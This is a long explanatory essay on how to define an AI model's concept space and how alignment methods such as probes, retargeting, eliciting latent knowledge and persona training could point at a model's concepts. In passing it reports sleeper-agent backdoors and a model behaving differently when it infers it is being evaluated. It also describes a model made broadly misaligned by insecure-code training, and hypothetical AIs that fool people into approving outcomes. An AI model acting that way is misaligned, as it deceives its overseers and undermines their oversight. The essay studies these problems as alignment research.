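# Defining a Model's Concept Space So That Alignment Methods Can Point at Its Concepts

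## Latent variables, latent spaces and concepts

The concept space of an AI model is the set of concepts the model works with, such as "tree" or "direction of motion", together with the values they can take and the relations between them. Concept spaces matter to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, because many alignment proposals aim a system at a concept it already has. But training produces a very large array of numbers rather than a list of concepts, and researchers have to work out afterwards what the numbers stand for. They do not yet agree on what it formally means for a model to contain a concept. A world of ten cells is enough to illustrate most of the vocabulary for discussing this problem.

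### A world of ten cells

The example comes from *Translating between Latent Spaces* (2022), a post from a research sprint under the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Circles move along a row of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9. One red circle moves one cell to the right at every step and jumps back to cell 0 after cell 9. Two blue circles in adjacent cells move together, one cell left or right per step, and both reverse direction when either reaches an edge. A cell that contains both colours shows only blue. An observer sees only whether each cell is blank, red or blue.

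When the red circle is in cell 2 and the blue pair is in cells 4 and 5, the display shows blank, blank, red, blank, blue, blue and four blanks, whether the pair is moving left or right. If the pair is moving right, it touches the right edge on the fourth step, turns round, and is in cells 7 and 8 after the fifth. By then the red circle is in cell 7, behind a blue one, so the display shows two blue cells and no red.

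Predicting the next row requires knowing which way the blue pair is moving and where the red circle is now, but the display shows neither. Each of these facts is a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain or predict its data but does not observe directly.

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* gives an example of why someone would posit a latent variable. Some scientists see only the readings of two sensors, A and B, each of which fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on about 0.0001% of timesteps. This pattern actually occurs on 0.01% of timesteps, a hundred times as often, so the scientists hypothesize an object that travels from A to B and call it a glider. They don't know that the sensors are in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, or that a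 glider is a pattern of five live cells.

### Two models of the same world

The sprint team described the ten-cell world with two Bayes nets, which are probabilistic models that spell out which variables depend on which others.

The object-centric model has three latent variables: blue location (0 to 9), red location (0 to 9) and blue velocity (−1 for left, 1 for right). Blue location is a borderline case because an observer can read it off the display. It counts as latent because the model's data are the ten cells, and location is a separate quantity that the model uses to predict them.

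The cell-by-cell model has no variables for circles. It has one latent variable for each cell, with six possible values:

| Code | Contents of the cell |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing |
| 1 | red |
| 2 | blue moving left |
| 3 | red, and blue moving left |
| 4 | blue moving right |
| 5 | red, and blue moving right |

Here are the two moments in both codes, with the left-hand blue circle standing for the location of the pair:

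| | Object-centric (blue, red, velocity) | Cell-by-cell |
|---|---|---|
| Starting moment | (4, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Five steps later | (7, 7, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0) |

(The post prints the triple (2, 4, 1), which fits the starting moment only if the red location comes first.)

A model's latent space is the set of all internal states it can be in. For the object-centric model, this is {0, …, 9}² × {−1, 1}, which has 200 members. For the cell-by-cell model, it is {0, …, 5}¹⁰, which has 60,466,176. At most 180 of those 60,466,176 states describe a possible moment, since the left-hand blue circle can be in nine cells, the red circle can be in ten, and the direction has two values. The rest include rows with ten red circles and rows where the two blue circles head in opposite directions. A latent space is therefore a poor stand-in for a concept space, because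 the model may never use most of it.

The two models predict the same rows, so testing their predictions cannot distinguish them. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* makes the same point with two people, Alice and Bob, who would offer roughly the same odds on any bet about what they can observe. Alice treats a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob gets his odds from a big, complicated neural net.

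Object-centric models also exist outside toy examples. Daniel, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a Latent Particle World Model on video alone, and it learned to identify keypoints, bounding boxes and object masks without human labels.

A world-model is the part of an agent that represents and predicts its environment. An ontology is the set of things and properties that the world-model uses to describe the world. The object-centric ontology contains a red circle, a blue pair and a direction, while the cell-by-cell ontology contains ten places and their states. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024), a research-fellowship paper, lists other candidates (classical physics, quantum mechanics, tables and people) and points out that an agent need not have exactly one ontology.

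Some writers use the two words interchangeably, including de Blanc (2011) in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He uses a simple kind of model with a finite set of hidden states. One matrix per action gives the probabilities of moving between states, and another gives the probability of each observation in each state. The object-centric model has this form, with 200 hidden states and a single transition matrix, because nobody acts in the ten-cell world.

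### Reading a concept off a state

*Translating between Latent Spaces* defines a latent concept as an abstract concept that changes across the training data, such as "blue direction", "location of all three circles" or "state of the 3rd cell". It uses the term "relationship components" for regularities that stay fixed, such as "the red circle always moves right". A relationship component takes latent concepts as input and returns how other latent concepts change.

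A latent concept identifier, or concept identifier for short, is a function that takes a state in the latent space and returns the value of one concept. For blue velocity in the object-centric model the identifier is trivial:

f₁(a, b, c) = c

It returns the third coordinate, so f₁(4, 2, 1) = 1 and the pair is moving right. The cell-by-cell model needs a function of the whole row:

f₂(z) = 1 if any coordinate of z is 4 or 5; f₂(z) = −1 if any coordinate of z is 2 or 3

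On the starting moment, (0, 0, 1, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0), the first four coordinates carry no information about blue. The fifth is a 4, so f₂ returns 1, in agreement with f₁. Five steps later the row contains a 3 and a 2, f₂ returns −1, and f₁(7, 7, −1) is −1 as well. So one concept is a single coordinate in one model and a function of ten cells in the other. (The post suggests that a decision tree or neural net could easily learn f₂ from examples labelled with f₁, which would be a way of carrying a concept from one model to another.)

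The formula for f₂ works only on states that the world can produce. In the state (0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0), the blue circles are moving apart, both conditions hold, and the formula gives two answers. In a row without blue, it gives none. This doesn't matter in the toy example, but researchers who modify a neural network's internal state can easily put it in a state that never occurred in training.

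The definition of an identifier is also very permissive. There are 2²⁰⁰ functions from the object-centric latent space to {−1, 1}, and one of them indicates whether the blue pair is moving right while the red circle is in an even-numbered cell. Few people would call that a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, defines a concept more strictly, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. Humans don't need to have a word for it. "Reusable" sounds like the right condition, but it is still informal.

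### The same vocabulary in a neural network

A neural network computes in layers, each turning one list of numbers into the next. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. In a language model, a layer produces a vector of d numbers for every position in the text, and the natural choice of latent space at that layer is the set of all such vectors.

The word "latent" means something slightly different in machine learning than it does in a Bayes net. In a Bayes net, a latent variable is a random variable with a probability distribution. In machine learning, as *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) points out, latents are in many cases a deterministic function of the input. Single neurons also often respond to several unrelated concepts, so a network resembles the cell-by-cell model without its table of codes.

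Researchers have three main tools for getting it back:

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. In ten-cell terms it is a learned concept identifier. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, training sets W and b, and g turns the result into a prediction.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Nobody has to name a concept beforehand; people look at the directions afterwards and try to say what each one stands for.
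- An intervention sets an internal variable to a chosen value so that researchers can observe what changes downstream.

The ten-cell models illustrate interventions. In the object-centric model, changing the starting state from (4, 2, 1) to (4, 2, −1) moves blue in the predicted next row from cells 5 and 6 to cells 3 and 4, with the red circle hidden in cell 3. The same intervention on the cell-by-cell model has to change two coordinates together, from 4 to 2. Changing only one produces the impossible state on which f₂ breaks down.

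The sprint team found a messier version of this in real networks. They trained two variational autoencoders on images of clothing. Each has an encoder, which maps an image to a point in a latent space, and a decoder, which approximately reconstructs the image from that point. To find "shoe height", the team encoded a whitened-out shoe, encoded it again with two white pixels added on top, and took the vector from the first point to the second. Moving along that vector made the decoded shoe taller, at least near the starting point. In the larger network it also made the shoe brighter, and the team tried but failed to separate the two directions. They judged these results by looking at the images, so the results are more an illustration than a measurement.

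### Having a concept, locating it, using it

Three questions about a concept are easily confused: whether the model has it, where it is, and whether a method can use it.

Both ten-cell models have blue velocity, in the sense that some function of their states always returns the right answer. For a neural network, the usual evidence is an accurate probe, but the probe may be computing the property itself. A classifier that received two successive rows of the display could usually work out the blue direction, yet nobody would say that the display has a concept of velocity. A probe for a property of words can also just memorize the words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes control tasks that test for this by giving each word a random label. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its accuracy is poor evidence about the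 network. Barez and colleagues also warn against concluding from low accuracy that a property is absent, since the probe may be too simple to extract it.

In the object-centric model, the concept is in the third coordinate. It has no fixed location in the cell-by-cell model, where the information is in cells 4 and 5 at the start and in cells 7 and 8 five steps later. There is also more than one correct way to read it from the cells. For example, a function that looks only at the leftmost blue cell agrees with f₂ on every state that can occur.

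Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, also found that more than one subspace of activations may carry the same concept in text and speech models. They test a candidate subspace for containment (all of the concept is inside it) and disentanglement (it is isolated from other concepts). In HuBERT, a speech model, a subspace for speech sounds passed both tests. Information about the speaker was separate from the speech sounds but hard to contain in any compact subspace.

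Alignment methods need different things from a concept, and a monitor only needs to read it. Barez and colleagues describe work on "sleeper agents", language models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. A simple linear detector distinguished triggered inputs from normal ones almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance). Detection did not require the model's behaviour to depend on the direction that the detector read.

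Being able to read a variable from a model's activations is often not enough to change the model's behaviour. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) studied empathy in three language models. Activations separated 40 emotional from 40 neutral examples by 3.1 to 4.8 standard deviations, a large gap, but adding or removing empathy directions at every layer shifted the models' empathy scores only partially at best. Other groups have had more success with localized interventions, so intervening at every layer may be part of the problem. Another possible reason, raised in *Representation Without Control* (2026), is that a variable researchers can read may have no causal connection to the output.

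Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on a probe for truthfulness. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features. Intervening on the features that aligned best with the probe flipped the model's behaviour 6.1% of the time, while intervening on features chosen with the help of the activations flipped it 17.6% of the time. The features closest to the probe were clearly not the best ones to intervene on, though neither figure is high and this is a small preprint about one probe.

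Control works for some concepts. The survey reports that interventions along a "refusal" direction can strongly change how often a model refuses requests. It adds that the model may also represent refusal elsewhere, and that passing causal tests does not guarantee that a mechanism allows reliable control.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) has the most direct evidence on why being able to read a concept from a model doesn't guarantee being able to control the model's output with it. It traced which internal components feed a concept probe and which feed the model's next word. Disabling components that fed only the probe substantially lowered the concept score for most concepts. When components that fed only the output were disabled, the concept score barely changed, but the next word changed in every case, except for a "reasoning" concept, where it changed in 92% of cases. So a model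 can register a concept with one set of components and produce its answer with another. This separation was weaker for truthfulness, where the concept score depended more on components that the probe and the output share.

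## Why alignment proposals need to point at a concept

An AI system that acts for someone has to identify which parts of its world model correspond to the things that person cares about. If the person wants strangers to be happy, some part of the system has to represent strangers and their happiness, and the system's builders need a way to connect its behaviour to that part. A pointer is a specification that picks out one concept in a model well enough for a method to read it, change it or optimize for it. The need for pointers isn't specific to neural networks, since it arises even for an ideally rational agent.

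### Values as a function of latent variables

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) uses such an agent as a stand-in for a human. The agent's world-model is a causal graph, a set of variables X with arrows running from causes to effects. Its utility function u assigns a number to every possible setting of X. The agent chooses the actions A that maximize

E[u(X) | do(A)]

which is the utility it expects, according to its own model, if it performs A. This is textbook decision theory, with the added assumption that most of the variables in X are latent. People observe light and sound. They infer trees, cars and other people, and they care about what they infer.

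In the ten-cell world, suppose someone uses the object-centric model and wants the blue pair to be moving right. The states (4, 2, 1) and (4, 2, −1) produce the same display, but this person's utility is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so their utility can't be a function of the display. A helper with the cell-by-cell model can still serve this person if somebody supplies the function f₂. Suppose the person also believes in a green circle that is always hidden behind a blue one, and wants the green circle to be in an even-numbered cell. Nothing in the cell-by-cell model corresponds to the green circle, and it isn't clear what the helper should do.

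An agent like this may never find out how much utility it got. In a later review of his post, Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch his name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. He would care whether his name was on the plaque, but if the contractor left it off, he might never know.

The agent can maximize u without calculating it. If u(X) is a sum of terms f(Xᵢ) and a decision affects only X₃, the agent can compare f(X₃) across its options and ignore the rest. Wentworth also assumes that the world-model works like a program that can generate an infinite list but computes only the entries someone asks for. So a person's utility can depend on variables they will never think about, such as the happiness of a particular stranger in Mumbai.

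### Ghosts, a hidden genocide and people one will never meet

*The Pointers Problem* opens with an AI that tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country. Most of the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world about as high as a similar one without a genocide. When mass graves do appear, usually in pictures of news broadcasts, the person ranks the world low. The AI infers that people dislike mass graves in the news, so it favors worlds where the killings stay out of sight. It has optimized the person's estimate of how good a world is by their values, rather than how good the world actually is by those values.

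One fix is for the AI to describe the actions it could take and ask the person to rank them. This would work for a perfect reasoner with an accurate model of the world and unlimited computing power. But real people can't predict all the effects of an action, their models may be wrong, and some actions don't fit into their models at all. For example, Wentworth notes that a premodern thinker might have had no way to represent genetic engineering.

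Not all values can be learned from behaviour. Someone may care about people their choices will never affect, and those choices then carry no information about how much they care. This would be true even of a perfectly rational agent, so correcting for human biases wouldn't fix the problem.

The hardest case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If ghosts don't exist, the AI has nothing to make happy, and deceiving the person would repeat the mistake in the genocide example. An AI that adopts the person's world-model will make bad predictions, but an AI that uses a better one may have no variable to plug into the utility function u. Improving the AI's model doesn't help, because the problem comes from the human's model, which AI designers can't choose.

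Wentworth defines the pointers problem as the question of which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world-model, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's world-model. A solution must establish whether a given latent corresponds to anything outside the model, and if so, to what. The latents for ghosts and perpetual motion machines probably don't correspond to anything, but the latent for trees probably does. The tree pattern recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree yields information about others, so even an alien with a very different world-model could recognize it.

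Wentworth thinks it isn't clear what "learning human values" means without an account of this correspondence. He compares it to learning to imitate grep, a program that searches text, without access to text.

The problem was not entirely new in 2020. An unsigned review that accompanies the post compares it to de Blanc's ontological crises, in which a single agent has to carry its goals over to a new model of the world. The reviewer's main complaint is that Wentworth's human has a fixed world-model, whereas real people learn. To fix this, the reviewer proposes a permanent ontological model with a set of states S_ont and a reward function r on those states. Its transition probabilities are only partly specified, so that many possible worlds fit it. Each hypothesis about the world then has its own states S and an interpretation map

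ι: S → S_ont

and the reward for a state s is r(ι(s)). The map has to respect the dynamics, roughly in the sense that letting the world run and then translating gives the same result as translating first.

In the ten-cell example, S_ont holds the 200 object-centric states and S holds the cell-by-cell states that can occur. The map ι sends (0, 0, 1, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (4, 2, 1), and r depends only on the last coordinate. An agent could adopt the cell-by-cell physics and keep its preference about direction, so caring about latent variables is compatible with learning. But this construction builds a map into every hypothesis, and somebody would still need to supply a map for an AI with its own hypotheses. The reviewer would avoid this by having the AI use the human's prior and utility function, and suggests that the AI could still outperform the human because it has different sensors and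 actions, including access to a programmable computer.

### Demski's five problems

Readers took *The Pointers Problem* to be about several different things. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates them. Goodhart's law is in the background throughout: an approximation of someone's values is almost never good enough to optimize hard. That is why getting the pointer right matters. He then lists five problems:

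- **Amplified values.** People can't evaluate options well enough for an AI simply to maximize their evaluations. Somebody has to say what it would mean for them to evaluate better.
- **Compressed pointers.** Nobody can write down human values in full. A designer has to supply a small amount of information that leads the system to learn the rest.
- **Identifiability.** Many utility functions fit the same behaviour. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help, and can leave a learner with exactly the opposite of the true values.
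- **Ontology mismatch.** Even a perfect description of human values would use human concepts, and the AI may describe the world in different ones.
- **Wireheading and manipulation.** A system that is still uncertain about human values may have an incentive to make those values easier to satisfy.

Demski reads Wentworth as writing mainly about ontology mismatch, with some of the amplification problem mixed in.

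His own example is depression. People talk about it as a hidden condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose humans could think of depression only as a single hidden condition, while an AI modelled all the interacting phenomena and had no variable for depression. The AI could make people believe depression was cured, which would be a disaster, or it could fall back on their cruder model and give up most of its advantage.

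Wentworth looks for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski thinks this is nearly right, but there may be no good translation, and then he would want the system to fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one. He points out that a person can believe someone else tracks depression better than they do. For example, most people would trust a psychiatrist with a Nobel prize for a theory of depression over their own judgement. Similarly, he suggests that the AI should use models that, according to human beliefs, track the things humans care about. The AI's estimate should correlate with the true value rather than the human's estimate, because the AI could make the human agree with it by fooling them.

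This places much weaker requirements on a pointer, since the AI no longer needs a variable that matches the human one. But people would need good reasons to trust the AI's estimate, and those are hard to find for a system whose internals they don't understand.

Demski also reworks the ghost example so that people base most of their morality on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors, including their reasons for being honest and for not murdering relatives. When they learn that there are no ghosts, they might keep the rules and drop the explanation, abandon everything the ghosts justified and keep only things like physical pleasure and dancing, or go through their values case by case. They wouldn't necessarily trust their own first reaction. A commenter objects that most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts, so the wish to protect one's family would survive. That seems right about ghosts,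 but the objection is less reassuring for concepts like "person" or "happiness", because a large share of human values depend on them.

### Retargeting the search

The most direct use of a pointer is to give it to an AI as a goal. Wentworth (2022) calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. It rests on two assumptions.

The first assumption is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many kinds of minds learn roughly the same high-level concepts. If it holds, the AI ends up with an internal concept that would make a good target, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction). The second assumption is that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the AI that can look for ways to reach many different goals. A route planner is a retargetable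 search of this kind, since the same program can find the way to any address.

With good enough interpretability tools, the procedure would be:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for the chosen target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it searches for ways to achieve that concept.

Retargeting the route planner means typing a new address, but in a neural network someone first has to find where the target is represented and how to write a new one. Wentworth expects this to be more like composing the target in the AI's internal language than picking a concept from a list. He also expects to repeat the retargeting during training, before a partly formed search can turn into a misaligned AI. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values".

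How much work it takes to point at a concept depends partly on whether the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. *Alignment Targets and The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023) argues that aligning an AI to a target takes less effort the closer the AI's internal representations are to human abstractions. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) raises the possibility that the right concept exists but is very fuzzy.

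Alignment researchers often divide their problem into outer alignment, choosing the right objective, and inner alignment, getting the system to pursue that objective. Retargeting would remove the inner problem because people would set the internal objective directly, but the outer problem would remain. Wentworth doesn't consider the strategy robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where he thinks a slightly wrong target would be fatal. He offers it as a baseline for comparing more complicated schemes.

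A probe can't provide the pointer the strategy needs, because it might decode "what the user intends" with near-perfect accuracy from components that the search never uses.

### Do models contain a search to retarget?

In the comments under the retargeting post, Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed the second assumption. He thinks it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported by weak arguments. Search also takes a lot of compute. A model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans and choose the best. It might consider ten plans, or a million, but then most of the intelligence lies in whatever proposed those plans, and changing the goal used to compare them may accomplish little.

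Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to mean brute force. A* is a standard search algorithm that uses a rough estimate of the remaining distance to decide which path to explore next. In a maze, a programmer can get such an estimate by ignoring the walls and taking the straight-line distance. This works for any start and finish, so the search stays fast when the destination changes. Wentworth expects trained systems to contain general methods for producing estimates like this one.

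Shah then distinguished a system that is one big search from a system that calls a search routine on subgoals it has chosen. The goal never changes in the single-search system, so training would tend to fill it with shortcuts that work only for that goal. In the system that calls a routine, most of the alignment work is in aligning the part that chooses the subgoals. Wentworth had something like the second system in mind, and he would retarget only the outermost call and let the system set its own subproblems. Shah agreed that this design was plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, though he was unsure where the concepts would be. He still expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to the domains they were trained on.

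They also disagreed about whether an adult human could be retargeted. Shah doubted that anyone could do it easily, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the result would be quite different from a normal human. His evidence was an acquaintance whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and dealing with a neighbour's complaints at a party. He argued that somebody who can do all that must have a planning process that accepts new goals.

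Another commenter raised a related objection, using the chess program Stockfish as an example. Its search can be retargeted, but much of its strength comes from shortcuts that only help it win. If the goal became having as many pawns as possible, its evaluation of positions would be useless and its table of solved endgames would need recomputing. A retargeted AI might therefore lose to AIs still pursuing the goals they were trained for. Someone replied that people with such good retargeting tools could retarget all the relevant AIs, which would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. This would work only if everyone who runs a powerful system cooperated.

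None of this 2022 discussion is based on measurements of trained models. Language models have since become very good at pursuing goals that users type in, which is evidence for Wentworth's view that general systems accept new goals. This ability doesn't establish that the models contain a separable search process, with the goal stored separately where a researcher could overwrite it.

Shah's other objection is that retargeting, unlike debate, gains nothing from interpretability tools that are only moderately good. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. One debater might use such a tool to show that certain neurons in its opponent are active, and argue that the opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Wentworth agreed that both objections were real cruxes.

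### What other proposals point at

Other proposals make different demands on a pointer. In the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which the Alignment Research Center described in 2021, an AI predicts what the cameras guarding a diamond will show. A thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, and the AI might represent the theft while correctly predicting a normal-looking video. The goal is to train a reporter, a component that answers "Is the diamond still there?" from what the AI knows. (A reporter that predicts what a human viewer would believe can look just as good in training.)

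In 2023, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a way to align agents that plan with a learned world-model and have another component that learns how good each thought or plan is. He proposed finding the activity in the world-model that represents a concept such as "human flourishing" and making the evaluating component treat it as very good. This is close to retargeting, except that the target goes into the agent's learned evaluations.

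Activation monitors read a property while the model runs, as the detector for sleeper agents did. Steering changes activations to change behaviour. For example, injecting features for sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm has produced the corresponding behaviour in an AI assistant.

Some proposals specify a human judgement instead of an internal variable. Demski describes several of these as ways of amplifying human values. Iterated amplification uses the answer a person would give with help from other, similarly assisted people. Recursive reward modeling has people specify a utility function with help from AI agents that are already aligned. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what people would think if they were somewhat smarter, knew more and had grown up longer together.

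| Proposal | What it points at | What it does with the target | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retargeting the search | An internal concept such as "what the user intends" | Optimizes for it | The AI plans competently for the wrong thing |
| Byrnes's plan | A concept in the world-model, such as "human flourishing" | Changes its value, so that the agent optimizes for it | The agent wants something that merely resembles the target |
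| Eliciting latent knowledge | What the AI knows about a fact, such as where the diamond is | Reads it; training on the answers would also optimize for it | People approve outcomes that only look good |
| Activation monitor | A property such as a hidden trigger | Reads it | Missed cases and false alarms |
| Steering | A trait such as sycophancy | Changes it | No effect, or unwanted effects on other behaviour |
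| Debate | The answer that wins before a human judge | Optimizes for it | A false answer wins when the judge is mistaken |
| Iterated amplification | The answer of a person with a lot of help | Optimizes for it | Mistakes by the helpers can carry over into the answer |
| Recursive reward modeling | A utility function that people specify with AI help | Optimizes for it | A misaligned helper can distort the next system's goal |
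| CEV | What people would want under better conditions | Optimizes for it | The AI acts on a judgement that people would never have reached |

A pointer that is accurate enough for a monitor may still be far too inaccurate to serve as a goal. A monitor with a slightly wrong pointer gets some cases wrong, and people can measure how many on a test set. But optimizing for that pointer can favour exactly the cases where it differs from the intended concept.

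The table also shows that a proposal can do without an internal pointer, but only if it meets some other requirement instead. Debate does not locate "truth" inside a model, but it needs a procedure in which the judge's verdict tracks the truth, and the judge works with human concepts.

### Whether an English phrase is a sufficient pointer

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, challenged the problem in the comments under *The Pointers Problem*. He argued that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably understand well what people mean by their words, and even what a wiser version of them would want the words to mean. If so, an English sentence should be enough to find the corresponding variables in the AGI's world-model.

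Wentworth answered with the example of an AI trained to maximize how often he presses a button. He offers to press it in exchange for a fusion power generator design. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still supply a design with side effects he won't notice until after he presses the button. For Wentworth, a pointer has to make it possible to get the AI to do what he means, which requires more than the AI understanding him.

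Ngo thought this conflated two problems, finding the variables that match a human concept and making the agent care about them. He called the second the motivation problem. To show how much a pointer then depends on the learner, he imagined four aliens. Alien A obeys any command it understands, so a precise English phrase is enough. Alien B learns from rewards and needs a few labelled examples. Alien C would acquire human values only through neurosurgery, so the surgeon has to identify a cluster of neurons. Alien D would need millennia of artificial selection to acquire them. If a pointer is whatever gets the learner to do what people mean, it starts to look like an entire alignment scheme.

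Wentworth replied that the same task comes up with every alien. The command to alien A has to cover everything the speaker cares about that the alien wouldn't guess. The examples for alien B have to reward the intended thing and leave no loopholes. The surgeon has to find the right neurons in alien C and make sure the match is robust. Wentworth also insisted that the existence of a matching variable only means that someone could construct a pointer, and that people would still need to know which variable it is or have some other way to pick it out.

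Ngo's distinction is useful and resembles the first section's distinction between having a concept, locating it and using it. An English phrase can be a good pointer for a system that reliably acts on the phrase's ordinary meaning. Whether a given system does so is an empirical question, which can't be answered just by showing that the system can explain the phrase.

### Training on written norms

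AI companies now rely heavily on written descriptions of how their models should behave. MacAskill and Davidson credit Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's model spec with drawing attention to the character of AI systems (*The importance of AI character*, 2026). If training on documents like these works well enough, nobody has to find the variable for "honest" inside a network.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) provides the best support for this view. Language models learn to simulate many characters, or personas, by predicting a huge body of text. Further training then selects and refines one of these, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. A developer can therefore use concepts the model has already learned, like "helpful person", without knowing how the network represents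 them.

In two experiments, written descriptions were enough to pick out a behaviour and make a model produce it. Berglund and colleagues (2023), as reported by Marks and colleagues, trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German," with no examples of Pangolin speaking German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents saying that it adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added type hints when it could infer that it was being evaluated.

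Other experiments show that training can pick out the wrong concept. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code for simple programming requests, and it then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. According to the persona account, insecure code is evidence of a malicious character. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer made the model broadly misaligned. The examples had pointed at "malicious" in one context and at "does what it is told" in the other. The researchers could discover this by testing behaviour because the misbehaviour was easy to see.

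Marks and colleagues don't claim that the persona account is complete. They leave open whether a language model has any agency of its own besides the Assistant's, and whether this could change in future models.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *A case for model persona research* calls the study of personas an especially tractable way to steer how AIs behave outside the situations they were trained on. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) grants that steering with personas works at present. Human-centred concepts such as "helpful" and "harmless" seem to be available in the model, and a few examples can select them. The most hopeful version of the plan is to let a model learn what humans mean by "good" and then use a few dozen training examples to point it at that concept.

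The post argues that this will fail for superintelligence even if the persona account is roughly true. The training text contains no real superintelligence, so there is no such persona to select. Developers would have to build one through large amounts of reinforcement learning, for instance on math and programming problems with checkable answers. Humans acquire and revise their values by a different process, so the author expects the two processes to develop the same starting character in different directions. In the comments, the author suggests a possible mechanism. When a model's attempts at a problem vary in quality, the components that imitate humans will be more active in the weaker attempts, because there is plenty of text by people of ordinary ability and none written at a level far above the human range. Rewarding the best attempts would then shift weight away from the humanlike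 components.

The strongest reply in that discussion comes from a commenter, Fiora, who expects the motivations that developers strengthen throughout training to persist as the model becomes more capable. Reinforcement learning on hard problems adds reasoning skill, but she thinks the new components are unlikely to bring wildly different goals. Developers can also alternate it with further training on character and on a written constitution. Her main worry is that relentless problem-solving might strengthen the persona of the single-minded AIs in fiction. Another commenter would avoid the issue by aligning AIs that do safety research at roughly human ability, whose personas should be well represented in the training text, and leaving the alignment of superintelligence to them.

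Both sides are extrapolating from the models of early 2026. The post gives a reason to expect the character to drift but doesn't estimate how far, and Fiora's confidence that it will persist is no better tested. For present systems, the evidence favours the persona view, at least for traits that people can recognize in a model's behaviour.

Honesty about things people can't check is harder. As a comment under Demski's post explains, training based only on outputs can't distinguish a model that has learned the intended concept from one that has learned to predict what the people giving feedback will approve. The two models may behave identically as long as people can evaluate the answers, and written norms don't help if the people applying them make the same mistakes. To tell them apart before they diverge, someone would have to look inside the models and know what counts as having the intended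 concept.

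## What a formal definition has to capture

A researcher who looks inside a model for the concept of honesty needs a way to tell whether they have found it. Philosophers, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have all proposed conditions for being a concept, mostly for purposes other than alignment. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, replying to critics in the *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, points out that a demanding definition would exclude many systems, while one that required only free combination would include young children and some computer programs. He leaves open whether any one definition is clearly best. Alignment researchers only need a definition that supports what they want to do with concepts, so they don't have to settle this question.

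### Earlier criteria

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and they identify that unit with a meaning rather than a word. The word "bank" can refer to a lender or the side of a river, and a reader may need the rest of the sentence to tell which, but the concept of a financial institution should stay stable wherever it occurs. They define a feature separately, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the concept and has a causal effect on its expression. This separation is useful because a network may store the same information in several places. But their definition of a concept depends heavily on the words "distinct" and "same", and they give no formal test for either.

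*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) proposes four tests for image classifiers, based on five conditions that the philosopher Jerry Fodor set out in 1998: concepts act as causes and effects in the mind, they apply to things in the world, they are constituents of thoughts and of one another, people learn many of them, and different people can share them. The tests cover most of these conditions. They use 18 invented words, each naming a combination of layout, shape and edge. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. Linear probes detected the components, and an erasure method removed the direction in the representation that best separated a component's values.

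| Test | What a model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Name images by layout, shape and edge | About 98% correct. When colour almost always matched the word in training, pretrained models still got about 75% on images where it didn't (chance was 5.6%) |
| Types | Represent "vertical" so that one probe recognizes it in new combinations | About 75% after narrow training of the probe, higher after varied training |
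| Modularity | Keep shape and edge intact when the researchers erased layout | Largely passed |
| Causation | Confuse words that differ only in layout once layout was erased | Every model failed |

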